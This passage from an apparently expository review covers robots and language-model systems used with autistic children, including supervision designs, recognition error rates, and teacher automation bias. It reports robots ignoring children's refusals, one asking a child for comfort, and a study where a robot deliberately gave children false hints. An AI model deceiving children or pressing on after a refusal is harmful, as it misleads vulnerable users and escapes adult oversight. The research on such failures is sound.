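In *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025) used a language model in MiRo-E, a robot that looks like a small animal with movable ears and a tail. Two ten-year-old girls, one autistic and one with ADHD, each took part with a parent. The pairs had 15 minutes to build a LEGO set. One person read the instructions aloud without touching the pieces, while the other built without seeing the instructions. They then swapped roles for a second set. The task was meant to be stressful, and the robot was there to help them stay calm.

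The researchers left the room and watched through cameras. When they saw an argument or a distracted child, they triggered one of five strategies, such as a breathing exercise or an invitation to stroke the robot. Each strategy included written instructions for the language model and a set of movements for the robot. The model then answered the parent and child on its own until the exchange ended and the robot went back to "sleep".

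When the girl with ADHD was close to a meltdown, the robot distracted her and she calmed down. Both parents said they had become more attentive to their daughters' feelings. But the replies were slow, and the software couldn't tell who was speaking. In one exchange, the robot addressed the autistic girl's father, and when the girl answered first, it kept talking to him. The robot also distracted her while it was supposedly asleep, and her father had to turn her attention back to the LEGO.

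Li and colleagues call their system supervised autonomy and cite Esteban's team for the idea, but they don't describe anyone reading or approving a reply before the robot spoke it. The researchers supervised when the robot joined in and what it was trying to do, but not what it said. The parents could best judge a reply, but the paper doesn't mention giving them any control. When the mother and daughter were busy, they asked the robot to wait or ignored it, as they might have done with a person.

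The stroking strategy shows why a parent's judgement might have been useful. The robot acted sad, said that it was stressed and asked for comfort. The autistic girl replied, "Sorry, Miro, I know you're stressed, but we have to finish the game." She may have been playing along or felt responsible for another unhappy team member. Her father was better placed to know which than researchers watching on a screen.

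Echo-Teddy, from a mostly South Korean team, goes further in removing the adult. It is a soft teddy bear with a small computer that sends the child's speech to online services and an OpenAI model. One design principle in *Echo-Teddy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is that the robot "should not need additional human support during use". Before a conversation, caregivers and teachers choose the topics and the behaviours to encourage. Administrators can also edit the model's instructions. The published design describes no way for an adult to approve or replace a reply.

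Five special-education experts reviewed the prototype, and the paper reports no tests with children. The experts wanted caregivers to have easy access to records of the conversations, preferably on a phone. These records would help an adult change the instructions for next time, but only after the child had heard everything the bear said. The experts' main complaint was that the bear took six to ten seconds to convert speech to text and back, because autistic pupils need quick and predictable responses.

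Both teams used small models, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable. They should say fewer foolish things and keep better track of who is talking. They may also make supervision seem unnecessary, but a more fluent reply is no easier for the teacher to check in time.

### Approving speech without stopping the conversation

The five designs with a robot choosing its own words or actions differ mainly in how early an adult can step in.

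| Design | What an adult could see before the robot acted | What an adult could stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM | The script and the software's reading of the child | The next action, by choosing another from a list |
| SPARC, during teaching | The proposed action | The proposed action, within a short time |
| NAO with eye lights | The emotion the software had recognised | A wrong reading, once the robot had announced it |
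| MiRo-E | The family on camera and the chosen strategy | When the robot joined in, and how |
| Echo-Teddy | The topics and the instructions for the model | The same, before the conversation |

Echo-Teddy's model finishes writing a reply before another program turns it into speech. During the delay before the robot speaks, a teacher could read the text on a tablet and block it without making the child wait much longer. But both teams want to shorten the delay, and both papers mention streaming, in which the system passes on each piece of a reply as soon as it is ready. A streaming robot can start saying a sentence before the model has finished writing it. This makes the conversation more natural, but it also means nobody can approve the whole reply in advance.

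One solution is to use the language model before the session instead of during it. The model could draft two hundred lines about trains for a child who loves them, and the teacher could delete the bad ones the day before. During the session, the software would only choose among the remaining lines. This would also relieve therapists of much of the unpaid writing that hand-operated robots require. However, the robot could no longer answer unexpected questions, and answering them is the main reason to give it a language model. This limitation hardly matters when a child is practising greetings or taking turns.

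A teacher could also let the robot speak freely and interrupt when necessary. This works for a long story, where the teacher can hear it going wrong and stop it halfway, but a six-word reply is over before the teacher can interrupt.

A third option is to hold back only the risky replies. The software would let the robot talk about trains without approval, but would send anything about death, injury or family to the teacher first, while the robot said something neutral. The teacher would have far less to read, and the child would wait only for the risky replies. But the software would then determine which replies the teacher sees, and it can miss some. It would probably catch "My grandmother died" but might miss "Grandma isn't in her chair any more".

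## When the robot is wrong

A robot error is any robot action that is wrong for the child at that moment, whether or not the machine worked as designed. If a NAO robot plays its reward tune perfectly to a girl who hates sudden music, the tune is an error even though nothing malfunctioned. If a robot's battery dies just as an overwhelmed child needs quiet, the robot has malfunctioned but has not made an error. An operator's mistake also counts as a robot error, because the child experiences the same wrong action whoever caused it. So does a failure to act, such as not responding to a child who has just said hello.

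Since the definition depends on a judgement about the child, two good teachers may disagree about a case. They can usually settle the disagreement by looking at the goal of the lesson. For the boy in Florence who echoed "Say hi to Milo", praising him would be an error if he was learning to greet people without echoing, but not if he was learning to speak up at all.

### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Classroom example | Who could notice |
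|---|---|---|
| Mishearing or misreading the child | A boy says "juice" and the software records "shoes" | An adult who heard him and can see the transcript |
| Wrong verdict | The robot praises a girl for pointing to the cow when it asked for the horse, or rejects a correct answer | An adult following the task, or the girl herself if she is sure |
| False or unsuitable speech | The robot calls a whale a fish, or jokes about dogs to a child who fears them | Anyone who knows about whales, but only someone who knows the child in the case of the joke |
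| Mistimed action | The robot gives a hint while a slow speaker is still answering | An adult who is watching the child and not the screen |
| Breakdown | The robot freezes halfway through a song | Everybody in the room |
| Carrying on after a refusal | A boy pushes the robot away and it starts the next trial | Someone who knows how this boy says no |

One event can involve several of these failures. When the software wrongly records the boy's answer as "shoes", nobody in the room can tell until the robot rejects his answer or offers him the wrong picture. Breakdowns are easy to notice and seldom mislead anyone, although a child may worry that they broke the robot. A wrong verdict is much harder to spot because the robot gives it in the same cheerful voice as a right one.

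The person who could notice an error may have no way to correct it. In a Wizard of Oz session, the assistant beside the child may hear "juice" clearly while the operator controlling the robot from behind a screen does not. The child often knows best when the robot is wrong, but many autistic children will not protest, and some lack the words to. Even an adult in a good position to notice an error can miss it after a long run of correct trials.

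### When the child says no

A robot that carries on after a refusal may be following its program exactly. In the discrete-trial format, a child who doesn't respond gets a prompt. If the program recognises only right, wrong and missing answers, it will treat a refusal as a missing answer and press the child harder. For example, when a child turns away or covers his ears, the robot might say "Look at me" or repeat the question.

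Children who speak little may refuse by pushing the tablet off the table, going limp or leaving the room. These signs can be ambiguous even to people. *Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children* describes an earlier study in which autistic children met a ball-shaped robot that expressed emotions by rolling, changing colour and playing music. Some pushed, kicked or dropped it, and others held it or picked it up. A kick might mean "go away" or "do that again", and a teacher works out which from the child's face and history and from what happens next.

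Silence is a particular problem for robots that depend on speech recognition, because the recogniser may produce text when nobody has spoken. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran 301,317 recordings without speech through Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of such inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. A robot that asks "Shall we play again?" could therefore receive an "okay" that nobody said. Developers can reduce the problem by filtering out stretches without speech before recognition. But special-needs classrooms are full of humming, tapping and scraping chairs. Other research has also found more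 invented text in recordings with long pauses, which some children in these classrooms need before they can answer.

Not every refusal should end an activity. A teacher will hold a child's hand beside a busy road even if the child objects, and may coax a tired pupil through one last exercise. The teacher has to judge how much each refusal matters, which a program with no category for refusal can't do. For robot sessions, the rule among the Dutch professionals in Huijnen's groups was to stop when the child lost interest.

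A school could also give the child a large button that halts the robot, so that the software has nothing to interpret. Some children would press it for fun, which would interrupt a few trials. Somebody would still have to watch, because a child in distress may forget that the button exists.

### How well machines recognise autistic children

The best recent evidence on speech comes from autism assessments. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, used recordings of clinicians interviewing children aged 3 to 13 about emotions and social difficulties. About half of the children were autistic, and most of the others had conditions such as ADHD or a language disorder. Even after the team had trained a large version of Whisper on interviews of this kind, its error rate was 35.0 per cent for the children's words and 8.4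 per cent for the adults'. (Errors include words that the software changed, missed, invented or credited to the wrong speaker.)

The software did worst with children who showed the most autism-related behaviour. Its error rate for them was 42.0 per cent for those aged up to eight and 38.8 per cent for older children, compared with about 33 per cent in both age groups for children who showed little. A standard system without the extra training had an error rate of about 96 per cent, averaged over children and adults. *Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations* (Ashvin, Lahiri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test on autism assessments, also found children's error rates 15 to 20 percentage points above adults'.

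All the children in Xu's study spoke fluently, because this version of the assessment requires it, so the results don't show how well the software would work for a child who has ten words. The robot might do better in a picture-naming exercise with five possible answers, which is a far easier task than an open interview. But *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025), a study of children's speech more generally, found notably high error rates for younger children and for single-word answers, which give the software no surrounding sentence to use as context.

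Studies of other speakers show that error rates vary too widely for an average to be much use to a school. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested commercial systems on people whose speech is slurred because they have trouble controlling the muscles involved. OpenAI's GPT-4o got fewer than 1 per cent of words wrong for mildly affected speakers and about 60 per cent for the most severely affected. The review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) gives error rates from 15 to 111 per cent for young children recorded in everyday settings. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because words the system invents also count as errors. Recognition keeps improving, but a school still needs results from pupils like its own.

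A robot's hardware can cause it to mishear a child, however clearly the child speaks. The editorial *Failures and repairs in human-robot communication* describes robots that have too few microphones, have microphones covered by other material, or make noise that interferes with speech recognition. For these problems, a decent microphone on the table might help more than a better language model.

Gaze is hard for software to detect for a different reason. In *Toward Gaze Target Detection in Young Autistic Children*, Deng, Kosloski and colleagues (2025) labelled 16,582 video frames of young autistic children in play sessions with a clinician. The team includes Pamela Rollins, whose centre helped to create Milo's lessons. The children were looking at an adult's face in only 6.6 per cent of the frames. A program that never reported a look at a face would therefore be right 93 per cent of the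 time, but it would be useless because it would miss every look at a face.

Deng's team first tried a model trained on neurotypical children. It greatly overestimated how often the autistic children looked at faces, and only 44 per cent of the looks it reported were real. The team then trained it on autistic children and added a second program to analyse the social scene first. This version found 76 per cent of the real looks, and 76 per cent of the looks it reported were real. A robot that used this version to reward looks at faces would give about a quarter of its rewards by mistake and miss about a quarter of the real looks. These figures are for single frames, and a robot could probably do better by combining several.

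Results on emotion recognition seem to conflict. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports software that matched experts' labels for 90.16 per cent of autistic children's expressions in sessions with a NAO, far better than DREAM's 64 per cent a few years earlier. Its developers combined two ready-made programs because such programs had been inconsistent with neurodiverse faces. But Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five expression models on children in general and found them close to chance on videos of spontaneous reactions, although they were 66 to 96 per cent accurate on posed studio photographs. All five often labelled an open mouth as surprise, when a child might be talking, laughing or breathing through a blocked nose.

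Hallmen's team also retrained part of each model on one collection of children's faces, which improved results on that collection but not on others. *Deep Learning Based Approach to Enhanced Recognition of Emotions and Behavioral Patterns* (2025) describes autistic children's expressions as significantly more variable. If the same happens with autistic children, a school shouldn't expect the software to reach 90 per cent with its own pupils. The experts' labels can also be wrong, since some children smile when they are anxious, and software that always agreed with the experts would repeat their mistakes.

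### A guessing game for preschool children

A robot can mishear a child and still give a sensible reply, because a language model can often guess the word from the context. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues, 2025) describes TalBot, which combines ChatGPT with Furhat, a talking robot head. TalBot leads a game called Alias, in which it gives clues and three children take turns guessing the word. The team tested and adapted the first version in Finland with 13 preschool children aged five and a half to six and a half, who had language difficulties, and seven educators, three of them students.

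In the team's published exchange, TalBot describes a striped orange and black animal from foreign countries. A child answers "tigel", which the speech recogniser passes to the language model as "dig". The model infers that the child probably meant "tiger". TalBot replies "Almost correct!", gives the correct word, praises the attempt and turns to the next player.

The researchers present this as a strength, and it does improve on robots that needed an exact match. But Alias is a game about finding words, and the child had found the right one. "Almost correct" was therefore unfair to the child, even though it was a fair response to "dig". TalBot also moved on at once, so the child had no chance to say "tiger" again after hearing it.

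Guessing from context can also produce the opposite error. A model that changes "dig" to "tiger" might do the same when a child really did say "dig", and credit her with a word she doesn't know. An educator sitting beside her could tell the difference, but the model received only the recogniser's text.

Poor speech recognition is the main fault described in the published account. The team also had to plan for children talking about their families or other personal matters, because their voices went to an outside company's recognition service. The language model steered such children back to the game, and adults were ready to step in if that failed. Sundstedt and colleagues don't report how often TalBot misheard a child, how often it recovered, or whether any of the thirteen children were autistic. The exchange shows that a language model can recover from a misheard answer, but a school would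 need the error and recovery rates to know how often it does.

### What errors do to autistic children

The closest evidence for autistic children concerns robots that are unpredictable rather than wrong. In *Predictable Robots for Autistic Children*, Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021) changed how much a robot's behaviour varied in a programme with 24 autistic children. The unpredictable robot never repeated a behaviour from one session to the next, according to the review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*. The children kept taking part, but looked less at the activity when the robot was unpredictable.

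The researchers think this could eventually harm learning, especially in tasks where the child has to look at something, though they call their evidence preliminary. A University of Twente summary of Schadenberg's doctoral thesis explains that autistic people often find change hard, and a child who is busy coping with it is not in a state to learn.

A robot that makes errors seems likely to be unpredictable in a worse way than one that only varies its behaviour. If "ball" earns a tune on one trial and "try again" on the next, the child has no rule to learn. One of the educators whom Alcorn and colleagues interviewed expected autistic pupils to love a robot because "it will say a certain thing back to you". Faulty speech recognition can remove that consistency. However, Schadenberg's team varied the robot's behaviour without making it give wrong answers, so their study did not test this. Errors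 can also be predictable. If a robot rejects "ba" for "ball" every time, the child may conclude that "ba" is not a word.

Autistic children may also be slower to stop believing a robot that misleads them. In a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a robot repeatedly gave false hints to 20 autistic children aged five to eight and to 20 non-autistic children. The autistic children took longer to learn to distrust it. Other experiments have found that autistic children have similar difficulty with people who mislead them, so the cause is probably not specific to robots. The groups were small, and a robot that deceives a child in a game differs from one that mishears. But if the finding extends to ordinary errors, an autistic child may keep accepting a robot's verdicts after a non-autistic child would have begun to doubt them, which gives the adult more reason to speak up.

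### What errors do to other children

Young children without a diagnosis keep track of whether a robot is reliable. Brink and Wellman reported in 2020 that three-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a robot that had named familiar objects correctly rather than from one that had named them incorrectly.

In real classrooms, a robot's social mistakes may cause more trouble than its wrong answers. In *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction*, Serholt, Pareto and colleagues (2020) analysed videos of groups of primary-school pupils playing a mathematics game with a robot, looking at what went wrong and how the children and others dealt with it. Most of the trouble came from the robot breaking social rules, for instance by interrupting or making irrelevant comments. Technical limitations could explain these lapses, but the group saw them as bad manners. A teacher who watches only for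 wrong answers would miss them. These lapses may matter more in an autism session, where the robot is often supposed to show the child how a conversation works.

*ELLA* (2026) reports similar problems at home with a robot that uses a language model to tell children stories and teach them new words. The robot interrupted children, sometimes replied too late to keep the conversation going, and misheard them, especially when other people in the household were talking. Parents noticed that their children slowed down, spoke louder and pronounced words more carefully to help the robot understand.

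A talkative child probably loses little by making that effort, and might gain from it. A child who has just managed their only word of the morning, and hears that it wasn't good enough, is likely to lose more. *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) warns that a robot's poor responses can harm people's dignity and well-being, and recommends keeping autonomy low when robots assist children. Low autonomy would prevent many wrong verdicts, but it would also take up adults' time, as the Hertfordshire nursery found.

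### Mistakes made on purpose

Some robots make mistakes by design so that a child can correct them. *Identifying Functions and Behaviours of Social Robots during Learning Activities* (Ceha, Law and colleagues, 2021) lists three main roles for robots in education, which are teacher, peer and "novice", a robot that the pupil teaches. University West's *What is it like teaching with social robots?* describes a doctoral thesis on one such novice, an inquisitive companion that a child teaches in a digital mathematics game. The thesis draws on more than 25 hours of video of what the teachers did while children taught the robot.

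In an autism session, a robot might hold up a picture of a sad face, call it happy and wait for the child to correct it. Many autistic children spend much of the day being corrected, and some would enjoy correcting somebody else. The exercise also lets children practise telling someone they are wrong, which is a useful skill.

The adult expects a planned mistake and knows the right answer, and the designer has chosen a mistake that is harmless. The robot can also accept the correction. If it calls a sad face happy and the child says "sad", the robot replies "Oh yes, sad" and gets the face right next time. After a real error, the robot usually has no such reply ready, and "try again" puts the fault on the child. A planned mistake can become a real one if the recogniser misses the word "sad" and the robot keeps saying that the face is happy.

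The problems Serholt's team reported occurred in a game of this type. The robot was supposed to know less mathematics than the children, but it also interrupted them, which nobody had planned.

Designers can make a robot's real errors easier to correct by borrowing techniques from planned ones. Nagae and Lee's NAO asked whether each of its guesses about faces was right, which made its misreadings an ordinary part of the game. Asking this after every answer in a spelling lesson would be tiresome, but a robot could ask whenever its software's confidence was low.

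A child who takes statements literally should hear beforehand that the robot sometimes gets things wrong. Otherwise, if the robot calls a sad face happy, she may learn the wrong word for it. Adults often prefer to say that the robot is "still learning", which sounds kinder but is untrue of a robot that plays a fixed script. Telling her that it sometimes gets things wrong covers both scripted mistakes and real ones.

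### A correct answer rejected

Suppose a seven-year-old autistic boy uses about ten words, and one of them is "ba", for ball. A robot shows him a picture of a ball and asks what it is. He thinks for six seconds, says "ba" and glances at his teacher. The robot says, "Not quite. Try again!"

The teacher knows that the student was right, and in discrete trials she usually has about five seconds to reward him. She can say nothing, override the robot, correct it aloud or stop the session. Each choice may teach him something about who decides whether an answer is right.

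| What the teacher does | What he may learn about the robot | What he may learn about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | It decides which words count | She agrees with it, or can't change it |
| Overrides it before it speaks | It understands him | Nothing, because he doesn't see her act |
| Overrides it afterwards, so "Well done!" follows "Try again!" | It changes its verdict for no clear reason | Nothing, unless he sees her press the button |
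| Corrects it aloud | It can be wrong about him | She listened, and her verdict counts for more |
| Stops the session | It stops when she wants it to | She decides when it ends, perhaps because of what he said |

The teacher can sometimes justify saying nothing. The boy may say "ba" again straight away and the robot may accept it, in which case interrupting would only have confused him. But he may also stop using a word that took months to learn. If the software chooses the next exercise from his results, it will record a failure and may give him something too easy.

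If the teacher can see a mistaken "Try again!" coming and overrides the robot before it speaks, the pupil gets his praise on time. The DREAM team debated the drawback, which is that a hidden correction can't show him that robots make mistakes. He will need to know that when he meets a robot without a teacher beside it. If the teacher overrides the robot after it speaks, the pupil hears two opposite verdicts in the same voice and can't tell which one to believe.

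If the teacher corrects the robot aloud, she should respond to the child first: "Yes! Ball. Robot didn't hear." She then hands him the real ball or whatever reward he was working for. She keeps it short because a long explanation may be hard for him to follow, and she blames the robot's hearing rather than his speech. With children who have more language, the mistake could lead to a conversation about communication itself, starting from a remark like "it didn't hear me." *Preschoolers' interactions with social robots* (Tolksdorf, Wildt and Rohlfing, 2024) reports a pilot study on whether robots can get preschool children to talk about communication in this way.

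Correcting the robot aloud also has drawbacks. Some children become upset when two speakers contradict each other. And if the teacher has to correct the robot ten times in a session, she has little attention left for teaching.

Stopping makes sense if the boy is distressed or refuses to continue, or if the robot rejects a second correct answer, but it shouldn't be automatic. Fuglerud and Solheim (2018), in *The use of Robots for Supporting Language Training of Children*, piloted a language robot with autistic primary pupils partly because these pupils need more systematic practice than the school day usually gives them. If the teacher does stop, she can do one more trial herself with the same picture, so that the session ends with his word being accepted.

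For this boy, correcting the robot aloud is probably the best response to the first error. Before the next trial, the teacher could add "ba" to the answers the robot accepts, if the software allows it. She could also judge the answers herself and leave the robot to ask the questions and play the tune. *Using Social Robots to Teach Language Skills to Immigrant Children* (2020) describes an Oslo kindergarten where staff helped children answer a robot's questions about pictures and decided whether the answers were correct, to reduce problems with speech recognition. This prevents the error, but an adult has to listen to every answer.

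Evidence supports the advice to expect this error, because speech recognisers do badly with children's single words and with children who show more autism-related behaviour. The five-second limit comes from established teaching practice. Zhang's experiment gives some indirect support for speaking up. The rest is professional judgement, including everything in the table and the decision to stop after a second rejection. Researchers could compare the responses by having a robot reject correct answers on purpose, but that would be hard to justify with a child who speaks only ten words. A more acceptable study would collect recordings of unplanned errors and check whether the child used the word again.

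The mistake may also be the teacher's. If the boy says "ba" for half the things he sees, "Try again!" may have been the better response, and she has rewarded a guess. She could play the recording to his parents, who may be able to tell his "ba" for ball from his "ba" for bath.

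## How a teacher can become subordinate to the robot

A teacher who tells a child "Yes! Ball. Robot didn't hear" has noticed an error, trusted her own judgement over the robot's response, and spoken up within seconds. After six months of the robot being nearly always right, the same teacher might let the mistake pass, even though she would still officially be in charge.

A teacher is subordinate to the robot when its script, pace or judgements determine what she does, whatever her formal rank. The test is whose version usually goes ahead when she and the robot would do different things. If it is the robot's, and she hasn't considered it and agreed, she is subordinate for that part of the session. The same applies if she has stopped forming a view of her own. A teacher can be subordinate for only ten minutes, or in scoring but not in pace.

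When a robot assists, the teacher decides whether to use its output. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a system that drafts comments on economics essays for teaching assistants to adopt, edit or discard. In a randomised trial, students revised their essays better with this arrangement. In teamwork, the teacher and the robot adjust to each other. For instance, the robot pauses when the teacher speaks, and she waits for it to finish a song.

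A written lesson plan also gives a teacher instructions, but she can wait while a child is still thinking and judge his answer herself. The difference from a robot is one of degree, since a school that makes teachers read a scripted lesson word for word has subordinated them to whoever wrote it.

### Three teachers

Suppose a robot gives a new instruction every fifteen seconds, and the teacher prompts the child and clears away the toys in between. Following its pace is no worse than following a recorded song, provided she pauses it when the child needs longer. But if a boy is slowly reaching for the right picture and she pushes his hand towards it because the robot is about to record a missing answer, the robot's pace has determined what she does, since she would have waited if she had been running the trial herself.

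A second teacher chooses the goals, watches the other pupils during the exercise, and copies the robot's score, "32 correct out of 40", into the child's record. She is free to disagree with the score, but she didn't follow the trials, so she has no basis for doing so. If she uses it to choose next week's exercises, she is subordinate to the robot in judgement, even though nobody has hurried her or given her an order. She would not be subordinate if she had followed the trials and reached about the same total herself.

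The third teacher spends the session reconnecting the wifi, changing the battery and standing the robot up again. In a survey by Schenk and colleagues, computer-science teachers often raised the concern that a robot should reduce their workload, not add to it. Maintaining equipment adds to a teacher's work but doesn't make her subordinate to it. She becomes subordinate when she puts the robot's operation ahead of the child's needs, for example if she keeps turning a girl's chair back towards the camera when the girl wants to look away.

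### The argument

The worry that a teacher may lose the ability to correct the robot rests on four premises.

1. The robot takes over the pace of the session and the judging of the child's responses.
2. People who watch a mostly reliable machine pay less attention and defer to it more.
3. Professional skills fade when people stop using them.
4. Pupils and managers come to treat the robot as the authority.

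So the teacher keeps the duty to correct the robot but loses the ability.

The second premise is about whether the teacher notices an error during the session, the third about whether she can still judge it after months or years, and the fourth about whether anybody listens when she objects. A weaker form of the argument could hold even if the third or fourth premise were false. But the argument fails without the first, because a teacher who still sets the pace and does the judging hasn't handed over any work she could lose touch with.

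The first premise is false for many of today's robots. In the Dutch trial of Pivotal Response Treatment, for example, the therapist triggered every instruction and reward. A robot that plays a fixed script takes over the pace but makes no judgments. The premise does hold for systems like DREAM's, in which software scores the child's response and proposes the next action. Elbeleidy and colleagues point out that as autonomy increases, the adult moves from controlling the robot's exact actions to supervising it, and then to reviewing its performance. They argue that this distance makes it harder for therapists to monitor and improve the therapy. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it describes the second teacher's position well.

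### Attention and deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies have found both errors among people using older automated systems in settings such as aviation, and there is also evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Complacency, a related problem, is checking a machine too rarely and missing failures as a result.

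In a classic aviation experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures in the constant kind. They detected failures in both kinds very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but a special-needs teacher almost never has only one task.

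The best evidence about teachers concerns marking. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The teachers then gave their own marks.

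When the fair mark was 8 and teachers saw a 5, those who thought a colleague had given it missed the fair mark by about 1.4 points on average. Those who thought an AI had given it missed by about 0.3 points more, or 22 per cent. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference. A robot that rejects "ba" for "ball" is judging too harshly, and teachers corrected that kind of error less when they thought it came from a machine. But the extra 0.3 points is small compared with the 1.4 points they left uncorrected when they thought a colleague was responsible, so most of the problem was a reluctance to move far from any mark already on the page.

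The researchers suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. The evidence for this is weak because the teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, and the paper says both that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's and that the AI label raised perceived ability. It is clearer that scepticism didn't stop teachers from deferring to the AI. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most of them said they didn't want to use AI for grading. The effect looked strongest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Those teachers are probably the ones who would volunteer to run a robot.

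The study excluded special-education schools, and each teacher marked one exercise on a screen, with no child waiting for an answer. In a special-needs classroom, a teacher who has known a boy for three years may trust her own judgment more than a stranger's marking scheme, but she also has about five seconds to decide and no checklist.

Other research suggests that deference has limits. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice on manoeuvres 75.3 per cent of the time when it was right and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they noticed some of its errors. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate an imperfect machine, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly to mistakes. A robot that freezes halfway through a song is unlikely to make a teacher complacent, but the teacher may learn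 to watch for freezing and still trust the robot's scores.

People also deliberately check less. Users of AI tools interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked the tools' work less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time, or when they were confident in the tools. This is often sensible, but each trial in a session looks unimportant on its own, so a teacher who reasonably decides not to check one greeting may end up leaving forty unchecked.

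Deference doesn't always harm the person it affects. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each required, with suggestions from an AI that was 95 per cent accurate. They tended to follow the suggestions, and their accuracy rose. If a robot judged greetings better than a tired teacher, a child might well be better off when the teacher deferred to it. The second premise is reasonably well supported as a claim about attention, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone is harmed.

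### Overtrust in robots for children

Ayanna Howard, a roboticist who has worked on rehabilitation for children, and two colleagues raised the worry about deference before language models made it topical. In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) define overtrust as accepting a risk because one believes that a robot can do something it can't, or accepting too much risk because one expects the robot to reduce it. In one of their examples, a patient in a robotic exoskeleton programmed for twenty repetitions shows growing discomfort, and they ask whether the physician will stop the session or assume that the machine knows best. They also imagine parents who let a robot therapy coach dictate a child's routine despite signs of distress, because they think it knows better than they do when to stop.

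These cases are hypothetical, but they are based on an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, including Howard and Wagner, in which a mobile robot guided adults to a meeting room. It led some of them to the wrong room first. During a staged emergency, people followed the robot even after it had guided them badly. Many said it knew more than they did or couldn't fail. In earlier tests in a virtual building, by contrast, most people who had seen the robot make a mistake chose not to follow it.

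A teacher has less reason to defer to a robot than an adult escaping an unfamiliar, smoke-filled building, who can reasonably assume that the robot knows the exits. The teacher knows her pupil better than the robot does, and she isn't in an emergency. A supply teacher on a first morning, or a parent who has just bought an expensive robot that specialists recommended, is in a position closer to that of the person escaping.

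Many teachers would say instead that a robot frees them to watch the child. The speech therapist in Huijnen's groups expected to concentrate better if Kaspar did the demonstrating. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), some secondary-school teachers similarly saw an AI marking tool as an aide that left them more time for bigger decisions about teaching.

This is a good reply for one-to-one sessions. Spotting a robot's error depends partly on watching the child closely, which is easier for a teacher who isn't also waving, talking and holding up pictures. She must also be able to receive the robot's assessment without looking away from the child. The reply is weaker in a class of eight, where the other seven pupils will take up whatever attention the robot frees. In the aviation experiment, people became complacent when they had other things to do. Borenstein and colleagues also cite the psychologist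 Sherry Turkle's warning that human carers who use robots may become spectators. A teacher in that position would still watch the child but wouldn't expect to act on what she saw.

### Do unused skills fade?

Deskilling is the loss of a professional skill through lack of use after a machine takes over the task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as a gradual result of automation bias, in which the skill erodes even though each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable. In robot sessions, a teacher could lose skills such as timing praise, telling a child's tired "ba" from a wrong one, and knowing when to withdraw a prompt.

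The field evidence on deskilling comes almost entirely from medicine. Endoscopists looking for growths in the bowel can now use software that highlights suspicious tissue on their screens. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland did without the software before and after it came into routine use. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling, and warns that the periods were only three months long and that the mix of patients may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

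A Norwegian trial then found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, then returned to about their earlier level once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. This is the better design, since the researchers planned it in advance and compared each doctor's results across the three phases. The result isn't conclusive, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the software had made no difference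 to the experienced doctors, who may never have come to rely on it.

Even if the Polish result is right, it does not apply well to most teachers. An endoscopist may use the software in every procedure, but each child at the Hertfordshire nursery used Kaspar less than twice a month, and the teachers judged greetings, requests and refusals all day without it. A therapist who used an autonomous robot with every client would be at greater risk of losing skills. A newly qualified teacher who had a robot from the start might never learn them.

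If teachers did lose skill, it might go unnoticed. *AI as Teammate* considers deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses because assessment scores fall, but teachers are rarely tested on how well they time a prompt. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed and often play down the loss. The third premise is plausible for heavy users but has not yet been proven for teachers.

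### Whom the pupils and managers believe

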